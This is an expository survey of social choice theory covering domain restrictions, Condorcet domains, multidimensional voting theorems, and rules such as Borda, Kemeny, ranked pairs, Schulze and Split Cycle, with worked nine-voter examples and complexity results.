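Value restriction is enough to prevent cycles. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Any two majorities share at least one voter. A voter in the first two majorities has the ranking xyz, a voter in the last two has yzx, and a voter in the first and third has zxy. All three rankings in the first row are then present, which violates value restriction. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so the majority relation is transitive.

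If people may report ties, then for each set of three alternatives, Sen's condition applies only to concerned people, those who are not indifferent among all three. The number of concerned people must be odd for every such set.

Each restriction fits a recognisable situation. Under single-peakedness, the middle alternative is never last. If a town must place a polluting factory along a road and everyone wants it far from home, the middle site is never first. When people sort the options into groups, there can be an alternative that nobody ranks second. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, people compare cities by continent first. Those who prefer Europe rank both Lisbon and Madrid above Calgary, and those who prefer North America rank both below it, so nobody ranks Calgary second.

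Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that value restriction is also necessary to guarantee a transitive majority ranking when everyone may choose any ranking from a fixed set. If the set contains all three rankings in one row of the table, any odd number of voters from three upwards can produce a cycle. For example, five voters produce one if two choose xyz, two choose yzx and one chooses zxy. But a particular profile can give a transitive majority ranking without being value-restricted. If three of the five voters have zxy, one has xyz and one has yzx, the majority ranking is zxy.

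### The exact condition for any number of voters

If the number of voters may be even, two rankings from the same row, such as zxy and yzx, are enough to make majority rule intransitive. With linear orders, the voters can therefore use at most one ranking from each row, or two of the six in total, whereas value restriction allows four.

Sen and Pattanaik also found the exact condition for majority rule to be transitive when people may report ties, which they called extremal restriction. It requires that for any three alternatives, however we label them x, y and z, if somebody has the strict ranking xyz, then everyone who strictly prefers z to x has the strict ranking zyx.

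Two voters are enough to show that the condition is necessary. Suppose one voter has the strict ranking xyz, and the other prefers z to x but does not have the strict ranking zyx. Then x and z tie. If the second voter finds y at least as good as z, then x and y also tie, but y beats z. Otherwise the second voter finds x at least as good as y, so y and z tie, but x beats y. The majority relation is intransitive in both cases.

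The condition is also sufficient. It allows three cases, which Ken-ichi Inada had identified and called dichotomous, echoic and antagonistic preferences:

- Nobody ranks the three alternatives without a tie. Everyone who is not indifferent among all three then divides them into a better and a worse group. The lead of x over y is the number of people who put x in their better group minus the number who put y there, so these numbers rank the alternatives.
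- Somebody has xyz and nobody prefers z to x. Then x beats z, so a failure of transitivity would require z to beat or tie with y, and y to beat or tie with x. Everyone who prefers y to x also prefers y to z, and so does the person with xyz. So fewer people prefer y to x than y to z. Likewise, fewer prefer z to y than x to y. If at least as many people prefer z to y as y to z, then more people prefer x to y than y to x, so x beats y.
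- Some people have xyz and others have zyx. Everyone else must be indifferent between x and z, and so compares both with y in the same way. If the xyz group is larger than the zyx group, x beats z and also does better than z against y. If the groups are equal, x and z tie and do equally well against y. The result is transitive either way, and the same reasoning applies if the zyx group is larger.

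The dichotomous case covers approval voting, in which each person sorts the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable. If people really have no finer preferences, majority rule ranks the candidates by number of approvals.

### Single-crossing profiles

We can also place the voters, rather than the alternatives, on a line. A profile is single-crossing if we can arrange the voters so that, for any x and y, some point on the line separates those who prefer x to y from those who prefer y to x. Economists use this assumption in models of income tax. If the voters are in order of income and one of them prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, everyone poorer should agree, since they gain more from redistribution.

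With an odd number of voters, the median voter's whole ranking is then the majority ranking. If the median voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side, and together with the median voter they form a majority. For example, the rankings xyz, zxy and zyx are single-crossing in that order, and the majority ranking is the second voter's zxy. This profile is not single-peaked on any axis, because some voter ranks each alternative last. The tax profile above is single-peaked but not single-crossing, since no voter in it has the majority ranking.

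*Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) shows that the existence of such a representative voter essentially characterises single-crossing sets of rankings. The condition allows less variety than single-peakedness. Along the line, each change of ranking reverses at least one pair of alternatives, and no pair can reverse back, so a profile on m alternatives contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings, or 11 when there are five alternatives. By comparison, 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings are single-peaked on a given axis, or 16 for five alternatives, because one of the two ends of the axis must come last, then one of the two ends of what remains must come second to last, and so on.

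### How many rankings a Condorcet domain can contain

A Condorcet domain is a set of linear orders such that majority rule is transitive whenever an odd number of voters choose their rankings from it. ("Domain" here means a set of rankings, not a set of profiles.) The results on value restriction imply that a set of linear orders is a Condorcet domain exactly when, for every three alternatives, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second, or never ranked third among the three.

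The rankings that are single-peaked on one axis form a Condorcet domain, and in 1978 Charles Johnson conjectured that none is larger. This is false even for four alternatives, where single-peakedness allows eight rankings but the following nine also form a Condorcet domain:

wxyz, wyxz, wyzx, ywxz, ywzx, yzwx, yzxw, zywx, zyxw.

Peter Fishburn's alternating scheme puts the alternatives in a fixed order and alternates between two restrictions on how voters rank them. Suppose the order is w, x, y, z. For any three alternatives with x in the middle of this order, no voter ranks x first among the three, and for any three with y in the middle, no voter ranks y last.

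The table gives the largest known sizes of Condorcet domains. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) lists all maximal domains on up to seven alternatives. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023) used a supercomputer to find the maximum size for eight, reported in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*. The figures for nine and ten are the largest found so far, and come from Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026) in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*.

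| Alternatives | All linear orders | Single-peaked on one axis | Largest known Condorcet domain | Share of all linear orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 | 0.56% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | 492 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 1,104 | 0.03% |

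The sizes up to eight alternatives are exact maxima. Fishburn's scheme first falls short at eight, where it gives 222 rankings instead of 224. For twenty alternatives, Karpov and colleagues found a domain of 3,155,366 rankings, about one in 770 billion of all linear orders. They also showed that the maximum eventually grows by a factor of at least 2.198 per added alternative. Ran Raz had proved that it grows no faster than bᵐ for some constant b, where m is the number of alternatives. The number of all linear orders, m!, grows faster than any such power, so the share of rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain shrinks towards zero.

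The size of a domain is a poor measure of how much freedom it leaves voters, although researchers look for large domains partly because they seem to leave more. In the domain of 224 rankings, only four of the eight alternatives ever come first, whereas under single-peakedness any alternative can come first.

Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, instead measure the average number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn a random ranking into the closest one in the domain. By this measure, some domains with 128 rankings represent voters better than the one with 224. In these domains, as in the example of the cities, voters rank whole groups of alternatives above or below one another. Among six-alternative domains that cannot be enlarged, the best is of this kind. In it, all voters take the alternatives in the same fixed order, and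 each voter puts the next one in either the highest or the lowest place still free.

### Beyond a single line

The guarantee depends on the shape of the axis. Suppose people are choosing a time for a daily event, so the alternatives lie on a 24-hour circle. Each person can cut the circle at a different point and have a single-peaked ranking on the resulting line. All three rankings in Condorcet's profile are of this kind, and Elkind and colleagues report that majority rule can again produce every pattern in McGarvey's theorem. If the alternatives lie on a branching tree and the number of voters is odd, one alternative still beats all the others, but the others may form a cycle.

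The same problem arises when policies differ in two or more respects. Suppose three committee members are deciding how much to change spending on schools and roads. The budget (6, 0) adds 6 million for schools and leaves road spending unchanged. Each member has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. The table gives the squared distance from each member's ideal to each of three proposals.

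| Member | Ideal budget | x = (0, 2) | y = (4, 0) | z = (2, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 4 | 16 | 20 | xyz |
| 2 | (6, 0) | 40 | 4 | 32 | yzx |
| 3 | (0, 6) | 16 | 52 | 8 | zxy |

This is Condorcet's profile. Each member has sensible preferences with a single best point, but the members share no line on which to place the proposals.

If the members vote on schools and roads separately, spending stays as it is. Their ideal changes are 0, 6 and 0 for schools and 0, 0 and 6 for roads, so the median is zero on both issues. But members 2 and 3 both prefer the package (3, 3), which reduces each one's squared distance from 36 to 18, so the outcome of the separate votes loses to a proposal that combines the two issues.

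Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that when people choose from a continuous space of policies with several dimensions, and their preferences are smooth and suitably convex, even modest differences in taste violate the earlier conditions for transitivity.

### Plott's symmetry condition

In 1967, Charles Plott found that a policy can beat or tie every other only if the voters are exactly balanced around it. Suppose the number of voters is odd, no two share an ideal point, and each prefers policies closer to their ideal point. Then a point p is unbeaten exactly when it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair lie in opposite directions from p.

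The balance is sufficient because any move away from p increases the distance to the ideal at p and to at least one ideal in each pair, so fewer than half of the voters can gain.

In the plane, the condition is necessary for p to be unbeaten. If more than half of the ideals lie strictly on one side of a line through p, a small move towards that side, at right angles to the line, beats p. Consider the lines through p that pass through no ideal except possibly p. If p were nobody's ideal, an odd number of ideals would lie off each such line, and one side would have a majority. So p must be somebody's ideal, and every such line must divide the others equally. As the line rotates past an ideal, that ideal changes sides. The division stays equal only if another ideal changes sides in the opposite direction at the same moment, so the two must lie directly opposite each other across p.

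For example, five voters with ideals at (0, 0), (2, 1), (−4, −2), (0, 3) and (0, −1) meet the condition, and (0, 0) is unbeaten. If the second voter's ideal moves to (2, 2), it is no longer directly opposite the third voter's. The point (−0.2, 0.3) then beats (0, 0) by three to two, because it is slightly closer to (2, 2), (−4, −2) and (0, 3).

With three voters, the condition requires all three ideals to lie on a line, so the budget committee has no unbeaten policy. Larger electorates don't remove the problem. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980). Their version requires that, for every cone of directions from p, the share of voters who want to move in one of those directions equals the share who want to move in the opposite ones.

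### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that if voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal and no policy is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, so any policy can be part of a cycle.

Suppose the budget committee starts at (2, 2) and holds these votes:

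| Vote | Members in favour | Their squared distances before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) against (2, 2) | 1 and 2 | 8 to 5, and 20 to 17 |
| (−1, −1) against (2, −1) | 1 and 3 | 5 to 2, and 53 to 50 |
| (6, 6) against (−1, −1) | 2 and 3 | 50 to 36, and 50 to 36 |

Each proposal wins by two to one, yet all three members prefer the original (2, 2) to the final (6, 6).

The method relies on reflecting a policy in the straight line through two members' ideals, which leaves its distance from both unchanged. A point just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both ideals, so these two members vote for it, though it may be much further from the third member's ideal. In the table, the committee does this once for each pair of members. Another three votes lead from (6, 6) to (10, 10), and each further round adds 4 million to both amounts.

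The committee can also reach any target this way. It moves outwards until its current policy is further from every member's ideal than the target is, and then everyone votes for the target. The argument works for any three voters whose ideals form a triangle, because repeating the three reflections always moves a policy outwards without limit. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, found that almost all policies generally belong to one cycle even when preferences do not depend simply on distance.

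The theorem shows that such paths exist, but not that committees are likely to follow them. Someone has to make the right proposals in the right order, and members have to vote for a small gain each time without looking ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that moving towards the centre of the voters' ideals is much easier than moving away from it. They measure how close the ideals come to having a centre by the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has at most half of the ideals strictly on either side. Under Plott's condition, these lines all pass through one point and the yolk shrinks to that point. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to lead a majority far from the centre.

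## Rules that secure an ordering by looking beyond the pair

Restricting the domain helps only a group whose rankings fit the restriction. A group that wants a transitive and complete ranking on every profile, with weak Pareto and no dictator, has to give up pairwise independence and let its comparison of x and y depend on where people rank z. Many rules then meet the other conditions, and some of them are in everyday use.

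Fairness, as well as Arrow's theorem, gives a reason to look beyond the pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Ann wants Bob to give her one of each, and Bob doesn't want to. A pairwise independent rule may consider nothing else about their preferences when it compares the distributions with and without this transfer. But someone who cares about fairness will also ask whether either of them envies the other's basket, which depends on how they rank the present distribution against a third one, with the baskets exchanged.

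We can compare the rules by applying each to the same nine voters. Four rank the alternatives xyz, three rank them yzx and two rank them zxy. Majorities prefer x to y by 6 to 3, y to z by 7 to 2, and z to x by 5 to 4, so majority rule produces a cycle.

### Borda's points

The points system in the earlier discussion of fixity is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. With three alternatives, a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1. Here x gets 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 points, y gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10, and z gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The collective ranking therefore ties x and y above z.

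Any rule that gives each alternative a number and sorts them by that number returns a weak order, even when there is a majority cycle, because "at least as large as" is a transitive and complete relation on numbers.

The position of z affects the comparison of x and y because a voter who ranks x above y adds one point to x's lead, plus one more for every alternative they place in between. Six voters put x directly above y, which gives x 6 points over y. The other three put y above x with z in between, which gives y 6 points over x, so the two tie. If one of the four voters with xyz reports xzy instead, y drops to 9 points and x wins alone, although nobody has changed their ranking of x relative to y.

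That voter has also gained by misreporting. According to the encyclopedia, people objected to this early on, and Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended the same method centuries before him, advised voters to swear an oath first.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* gives a more extreme example with four voters and five alternatives. One voter puts x first and y last, while the other three put y directly above x. Under the Borda count, the first voter gives x a 4-point lead over y and the others each give y a 1-point lead over x, so x ranks above y even though three of the four voters prefer y. The gap between x and y in a voter's ranking depends on which other alternatives are listed, and adding three similar candidates can make a mild preference look strong. This weakens the defence that a wide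 gap is evidence of a strong preference.

### Kemeny's nearest ranking

In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule that chooses the possible ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Each voter casts one vote on each pair, so nine voters cast 27 votes on three pairs.

| Ranking | Votes it agrees with | Total |
|---|---|---|
| xyz | 6 + 7 + 4 | 17 |
| yzx | 7 + 5 + 3 | 15 |
| yxz | 3 + 4 + 7 | 14 |
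| zxy | 5 + 6 + 2 | 13 |
| xzy | 4 + 2 + 6 | 12 |
| zyx | 2 + 3 + 5 | 10 |

Kemeny's rule therefore returns xyz. Equivalently, the rule minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. The Kendall–tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, and xyz has a total distance of 27 − 17 = 10 from the nine rankings.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, describes another way to count the disagreements. Every ranking disagrees with at least 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 votes, because the best it can do is match the majority on each pair. Each majority it overrides adds that majority's margin to the total. The ranking xyz overrides only "z over x", which has a margin of 1, so its total is 9 + 1 = 10. Kemeny's rule therefore removes all the cycles by overriding the set of majorities with the smallest possible total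 margin. If there are no cycles or ties, it returns the majority ranking.

The rule also has a statistical justification. The Mallows model assumes that there is a correct ranking and that each voter independently reports a ranking whose probability falls by a constant factor with every pair it gets wrong. The probability of the profile then depends only on the total number of disagreements, so Kemeny's ranking makes the observed votes most likely. This argument is more suitable for a panel of judges estimating a correct ranking than for voters who want different things.

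Several rankings may tie for closest. On Condorcet's three-voter profile, xyz, yzx and zxy each agree with five of the nine pairwise votes, and a group that needs a single linear order must break the tie in a way that favours some voter or some alternative. The Borda count gives each alternative 3 points, so it can rank all three as tied.

### How a third alternative reverses a pair

Now suppose that the two voters with zxy change to zyx. All nine voters still compare x and z as before, but y now beats x by 5 to 4, and the cycle is gone. The majority ranking is yzx, and Kemeny's rule returns it with 17 votes, against 15 for xyz. The group has moved from "x over z" to "z over x" because two voters changed how they rank x and y.

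*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* cites a theorem by John Patty and Elizabeth Penn that makes the violation easy to locate. Pairwise independence, the theorem states, is equivalent to requiring that when one voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives, only the group's comparison of those two can change. The two voters here each swap x and y. After the first swap, xyz and yzx tie with 16 votes each, and after the second, yzx wins.

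The reversal is less arbitrary than it looks, because a majority of 5 to 4 preferred z to x in both profiles. Kemeny's rule overrode that majority in the original profile because no ranking could agree with every majority, and this was the narrowest. In the new profile, a ranking can agree with all of them, so the rule places z above x. Still, someone who wants z to rank above x could achieve it by campaigning for y.

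Baigent's theorem, described earlier, shows that with four or more alternatives, any rule that prevents such reversals, satisfies weak Pareto and still produces a weak order gives somebody a veto.

### Breaking cycles at their weakest link

Kemeny's rule weighs all the majorities together. Other rules discard each cycle's narrowest majority, which is "z over x" in the nine-voter profile. They differ in how they then treat that pair.

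Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each one unless that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the nine voters, it accepts "y over z" with a margin of 5 and "x over y" with a margin of 3. It then rejects "z over x", which would complete the cycle. The accepted majorities give the ranking xyz.

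If no pair is tied and no two margins are equal, the result is always a linear order. The rule rejects a majority only when a chain of accepted majorities already runs in the opposite direction, so every pair ends up connected by a chain in exactly one direction. When margins are equal, the group needs an order in which to consider those majorities, and different orders may lead to different rankings.

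The method in Schulze (2018), *The Schulze Method of Voting*, compares chains of majorities, called paths. A path's strength is its narrowest margin, and x ranks above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path back. For the nine voters, the path from x through y to z has margins of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3. The only path back is direct and has a strength of 1. The method therefore ranks x above z, and the full result is again xyz.

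The resulting relation is transitive even when the majorities cycle. We write s(x, y) for the strength of the strongest path from x to y. Joining a path from x to y with one from y to z gives a path as strong as the weaker of the two, so s(x, z) is at least the smaller of s(x, y) and s(y, z).

Suppose x ranks above y and y above z, but x does not rank above z. Then s(z, x) is at least s(x, z), which is at least the smaller of s(x, y) and s(y, z).

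- If s(x, y) is the smaller, going from y through z to x shows that s(y, x) is at least s(x, y). But x ranks above y, which is a contradiction.
- If s(y, z) is the smaller, going from z through x to y shows that s(z, y) is at least s(y, z). But y ranks above z, which is also a contradiction.

Schulze's relation can have gaps, however. When the two council members have the rankings xyz and zxy, they split evenly on z against each of the others, so the relation ranks x over y and leaves z unranked, as the intersection rule did. As before, treating the gaps as ties would not give a weak order, so a council that needs a weak order has to add a tie-breaking procedure, such as the one Schulze supplies.

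The Debian software project adopted the method in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and Schulze counted more than 200 organisations using it in October 2026, with over four million members between them.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, object to ranking alternatives through indirect paths because they find it hard to explain to a candidate's supporters that the candidate has lost to a rival whom no majority prefers. Under their rule, Split Cycle, we simultaneously discard the narrowest majority in every cycle and keep the rest. So x beats y only if a majority prefers x to y by a margin larger than the strength of any path from y back to x. For the nine voters, x beats y and y beats z, but x and z remain unranked.

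That relation is not transitive. In one of their examples, with four candidates, the surviving majorities prefer w to x, x to y and y to z, while the discarded ones prefer y to w, z to x and z to w. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method rank all four candidates as wxyz, which overrides the three discarded majorities. Split Cycle leaves those three pairs unranked. It still never returns a cycle, because it discards the narrowest majority in any cycle, so at least one candidate is always unbeaten.

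| Rule | Original nine voters | After two voters switch to zyx | What the rule always returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | x level with y, both over z | yxz | a weak order |
| Kemeny | xyz | yzx | a linear order, once ties between rankings are broken |
| Ranked pairs | xyz | yzx | a linear order, once ties between margins are broken |
| Schulze | xyz | yzx | a transitive relation, possibly with gaps |
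| Split Cycle | x over y, y over z, x and z unranked | yzx | an acyclic relation |

Split Cycle is the only rule in the table that never reverses a pair unless somebody changes their comparison of the two. It ranked neither x nor z over the other before the switch, and it ranks z over x afterwards. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* traces this to Coherent IIA, a weaker form of independence that Split Cycle satisfies. Coherent IIA requires that if x beats y and nobody changes their comparison of the two, x still beats y after we remove other candidates or shrink the margins on other pairs. These changes can't create new cycles or strengthen old ones.

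*An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) shows why this excludes reversals. Suppose x beat y in one profile and y beat x in another, although each voter ranked x and y the same way in both. Removing every other candidate would turn both profiles into the same two-candidate election, in which x would have to beat y and y would have to beat x.

The drawback of Split Cycle is that it leaves more candidates unbeaten. Every candidate who wins under ranked pairs or Schulze's method also wins under Split Cycle, but some Split Cycle winners lose under those methods. Holliday and Pacuit argue that the extra decisiveness of the other rules is often undesirable. They simulated elections with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, and examined those in which Schulze's method left fewer winners than Split Cycle. In more than half of these, some candidate who lost under Schulze's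 method would have won if a particular rival had not run, even though a majority preferred that candidate to the rival.

### Copying the most representative voter

A group can also adopt one member's ranking and let the choice of member depend on the profile. Endriss and Grandi call this a representative-voter rule. A dictatorship is the special case that chooses the same member every time, but a representative-voter rule need not have a dictator.

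These rules preserve every property because the collective relation is always one of the individual relations, as it is under the rule that always copies the same person.

Conversely, a rule that preserves every property must always return one of the relations that people submitted. On any particular profile, being one of the submitted relations is a property that all the individual relations share, so the collective relation must have it too.

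The group still has to decide who is most representative. Endriss and Grandi suggest choosing the voter whose relation is closest to the result of majority rule, but this leaves the nine voters tied, because the three rankings they hold each disagree with the majority cycle on exactly one pair. The group could instead choose the ranking with the smallest total distance from everybody's. The totals are 10 for xyz, 12 for yzx and 14 for zxy, so the group copies one of the four voters with xyz. After the two voters switch, it copies a voter with yzx, so this rule violates pairwise independence too.

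Copying one voter's ranking may give a result further from the voters than necessary. Suppose three people rank six alternatives as vuwxyz, uvxwyz and uvwxzy. Each ranking swaps a different pair of neighbours in uvwxyz, which is the majority ranking and has a total distance of 3 from the three submitted rankings. But nobody submitted uvwxyz, and any two of the submitted rankings differ on two pairs, so copying a voter gives a total distance of 4.

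The loss is limited, because the best voter's ranking has a total distance of at most 2 − 2/n times that of Kemeny's ranking K, where n is the number of voters. The distance between two voters' rankings is at most the sum of their distances from K. Adding this up over all pairs of voters shows that the average total distance of the voters' rankings is within the limit, and the best voter's ranking does at least as well as the average. For three voters the limit is 4/3, which the example reaches.

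Finding the best voter is also quick, since it only requires comparing the submitted rankings with one another. For this reason, *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014) proposes such rules as a substitute for finding the nearest consistent outcome.

### How hard it is to find the nearest ranking

Kemeny's rule chooses among all m! rankings of m alternatives, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings for twenty alternatives. A computer can avoid checking each ranking by finding the best order for every small set of alternatives, then using those results to order larger sets. Twenty alternatives form about a million sets, but that number doubles with each added alternative.

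John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some ranking has at most a given total distance from the voters' rankings. Finding the ranking with the smallest total distance is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in every case in a time that grows no faster than a power of the input's size.

The difficulty disappears with two voters, because each voter's ranking is a nearest ranking. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for four voters and for every larger even number, and asked about the case of three. Bachmeier and colleagues later proved that it is NP-hard for seven, which left only the cases of three and five open.

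In July 2026, Peters and Madarasi independently proved in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters. The result extends to every larger odd number, since adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged. So the problem is easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for any fixed number from three up.

The case of an odd number of voters took longer to resolve because pairs cannot tie. With an even number, researchers can construct a proof in which most pairs are tied and concentrate on the rest. With an odd number, every pair has a majority, and each of these majorities may count against a ranking.

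Peters's proof starts from the max-cut problem, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes six large blocks of candidates, A to F. Earlier blocks beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Three voters can produce these majorities with the rankings AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. Every order of the blocks overrides at least three of these majorities, and only ABCDEF and DAEBFC override exactly three. These two orders represent the two sides of the division.

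Each link of the network adds two more candidates. One can be placed with less disagreement if at least one end of the link is on the first side, and the other if at least one end is on the second side. Both reductions are possible only when the ends are on different sides, so a nearest ranking gives the division that separates the ends of the most links. A fast method for Kemeny's rule would therefore also solve max-cut, which is NP-hard.

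GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found this construction in about four hours, after finding a more complicated one for five voters. Peters then simplified it with the help of AI models and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

Finding out who wins is harder still. To confirm that x comes first in some nearest ranking, we have to find a ranking with x on top and also know that no other ranking is closer. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel showed that this problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve if it could submit a single batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. Madarasi proved that the winner problem is Θ₂ᵖ-complete even with three voters. With three voters, checking whether a proposed ranking is a nearest one is coNP-complete, so a committee may be unable to verify its own result.

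Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy if every majority contains more than two-thirds of the voters, because there are then no cycles and the majority ranking is the only nearest one. If every majority contains exactly two-thirds, the problem is NP-hard. With nine voters, it is therefore easy if every majority has at least seven members, and hard if every majority has exactly six.

These results concern the exact optimum. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) lists several fast methods whose total distance is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum:

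| Method | At most this multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| Minimise the total change in the alternatives' positions | 2 |
| Sort by pairwise wins minus losses (Copeland's method) | 4 |
| Sort by total votes against, which gives the Borda order | 5 |

For the nine voters, the Borda count leaves x and y tied. Breaking the tie in favour of x gives Kemeny's ranking, with a distance of 10, and breaking it in favour of y gives yxz, with a distance of 13.

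*Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (2025) builds on a method by Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy that can, in theory, find a ranking whose total distance is within any fixed percentage of the minimum. It runs in polynomial time, although the time increases steeply as the percentage shrinks. An approximate ranking is just as transitive and complete as an exact one, so a search engine merging several lists of results loses little by using it. The approximation matters more in an election, because two rankings with almost the same total distance can put different candidates first.

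### Ballots with grades

All these rules use only rankings. A group can collect more information by asking each voter to grade the alternatives on a common scale. It can then rank the alternatives by their median grades. The median is the middle grade when we list an alternative's grades from best to worst.

Suppose the nine voters give these grades:

| Voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | excellent | good | poor |
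| 3 | poor | excellent | fair |
| 2 | good | poor | excellent |

The median grade, the fifth of nine, is "good" for x and y and "fair" for z, so x and y tie above z. If the first four voters graded y only "fair", y's median would drop to "fair", although everyone's ranking would stay the same.

The result is always a weak order, because each alternative has one median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with an odd number of voters, median grading also satisfies the remaining conditions of Arrow's theorem, restated for grades. In particular, the collective comparison of x and y depends only on the grades voters give those two. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns rules that take rankings as input. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed the idea into a voting method called majority judgment, which uses more of the information in the grades. Arrow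 acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover graded ballots.

But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. In the table, three voters call y excellent and four call it good. If the four are stricter graders, they may think as highly of y as the three do. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely, a profile of grades contains no more information than the underlying rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

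## The same obstacle in other relations and in sets of judgments

The rules in the previous section produce an ordering by giving up independence. A group that keeps independence can face the same obstacle even when it combines something other than rankings, such as groupings of similar items or answers to linked legal questions. The proofs that led to oligarchies and dictators used only a few features of transitivity and completeness, and other properties share those features.

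### Three features to look for

Endriss and Grandi name three features that a property of relations may have. In the patterns below, e₁, e₂ and e₃ are comparisons such as xRy. Each pattern has to hold only under suitable side conditions, which fix some other comparisons as accepted and others as rejected.

| Feature | In plain words | Pattern | Example | Effect on winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
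| Contagious | accepting one comparison can force a linked one | if e₁, then e₂ | with yRz accepted, transitivity makes xRy force xRz | the same coalitions win for every comparison |
| Implicative | two accepted comparisons can force a third | if e₁ and e₂, then e₃ | xRy and yRz force xRz | overlaps of winning coalitions win, and so do larger coalitions |
| Disjunctive | at least one of two comparisons must be accepted | e₁ or e₂ | completeness requires xRy or yRx | of any coalition and its complement, at least one wins |

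One instance is enough to make a property implicative or disjunctive, but contagion must hold for any three items x, y and z. That is, xRy must be able to force yRz, or to force zRx, or to force each of xRz and zRy under different side conditions.

The proofs assign different relations to different people, so the patterns must also allow more than one combination of comparisons. For a disjunctive property, some relation with the property must contain e₁ but not e₂, and another must contain e₂ but not e₁. For an implicative property, people must be able to accept any of five combinations of the three comparisons: none, e₁ alone, e₂ alone, e₁ and e₃ without e₂, or all three.

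Suppose there are at least three items and finitely many people, and a rule is unanimous, grounded and edge independent. If it preserves a property that is contagious and implicative, it is an oligarchy. If the property is also disjunctive, the rule is a dictatorship. (As before, this leaves aside the comparison of each item with itself.)

The table applies the test to some common properties. Its last column gives a rule for two or more people that preserves the property without a dictator.

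| Property | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive | Preserved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | no | no | no | intersection, union |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | no | intersection |
| Completeness | no | no | yes | union |
| Non-emptiness: at least one pair is related | no | no | yes | union |
| Negative transitivity: if xRy, then xRz or zRy for every z | yes | no | yes | union |
| Connectedness: if xRy and xRz, then yRz or zRy | yes | yes | yes | no such rule |

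A group that wants two properties at once can combine their rows. Transitivity combined with either completeness or negative transitivity has all three features, which gives Arrow's theorem for edge-independent rules. Pedrito Maynard-Zhang and Daniel Lehmann designed a method for merging several agents' beliefs, in which each agent ranks possible states of the world by plausibility. They replaced completeness with negative transitivity and weakened independence, and they credited both changes with avoiding Arrow's result. Endriss and Grandi point out that replacing completeness with negative transitivity makes no difference by itself, so the weaker independence condition must be responsible.

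A property without these features can still be hard to preserve. Acyclicity has none of them, because it only rules out combinations of comparisons and never requires accepting any particular comparison. The theorems therefore do not apply to it, but acyclic rules must still give people vetoes when there are many alternatives.

### Connectedness

Connectedness requires any two successors of the same item to be related to each other. Suppose the members of a committee each draw up a chart of who answers to whom in a new organisation, with xRy meaning "x answers to y". In a connected chart, if x answers to both y and z, then y answers to z or z answers to y.

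The intersection rule does not preserve this. Suppose one member has x answering to y and z, and y to z, while another has x answering to y and z, and z to y. They agree only that x answers to both. The union rule also fails, since one member may have x answering only to y and another may have x answering only to z.

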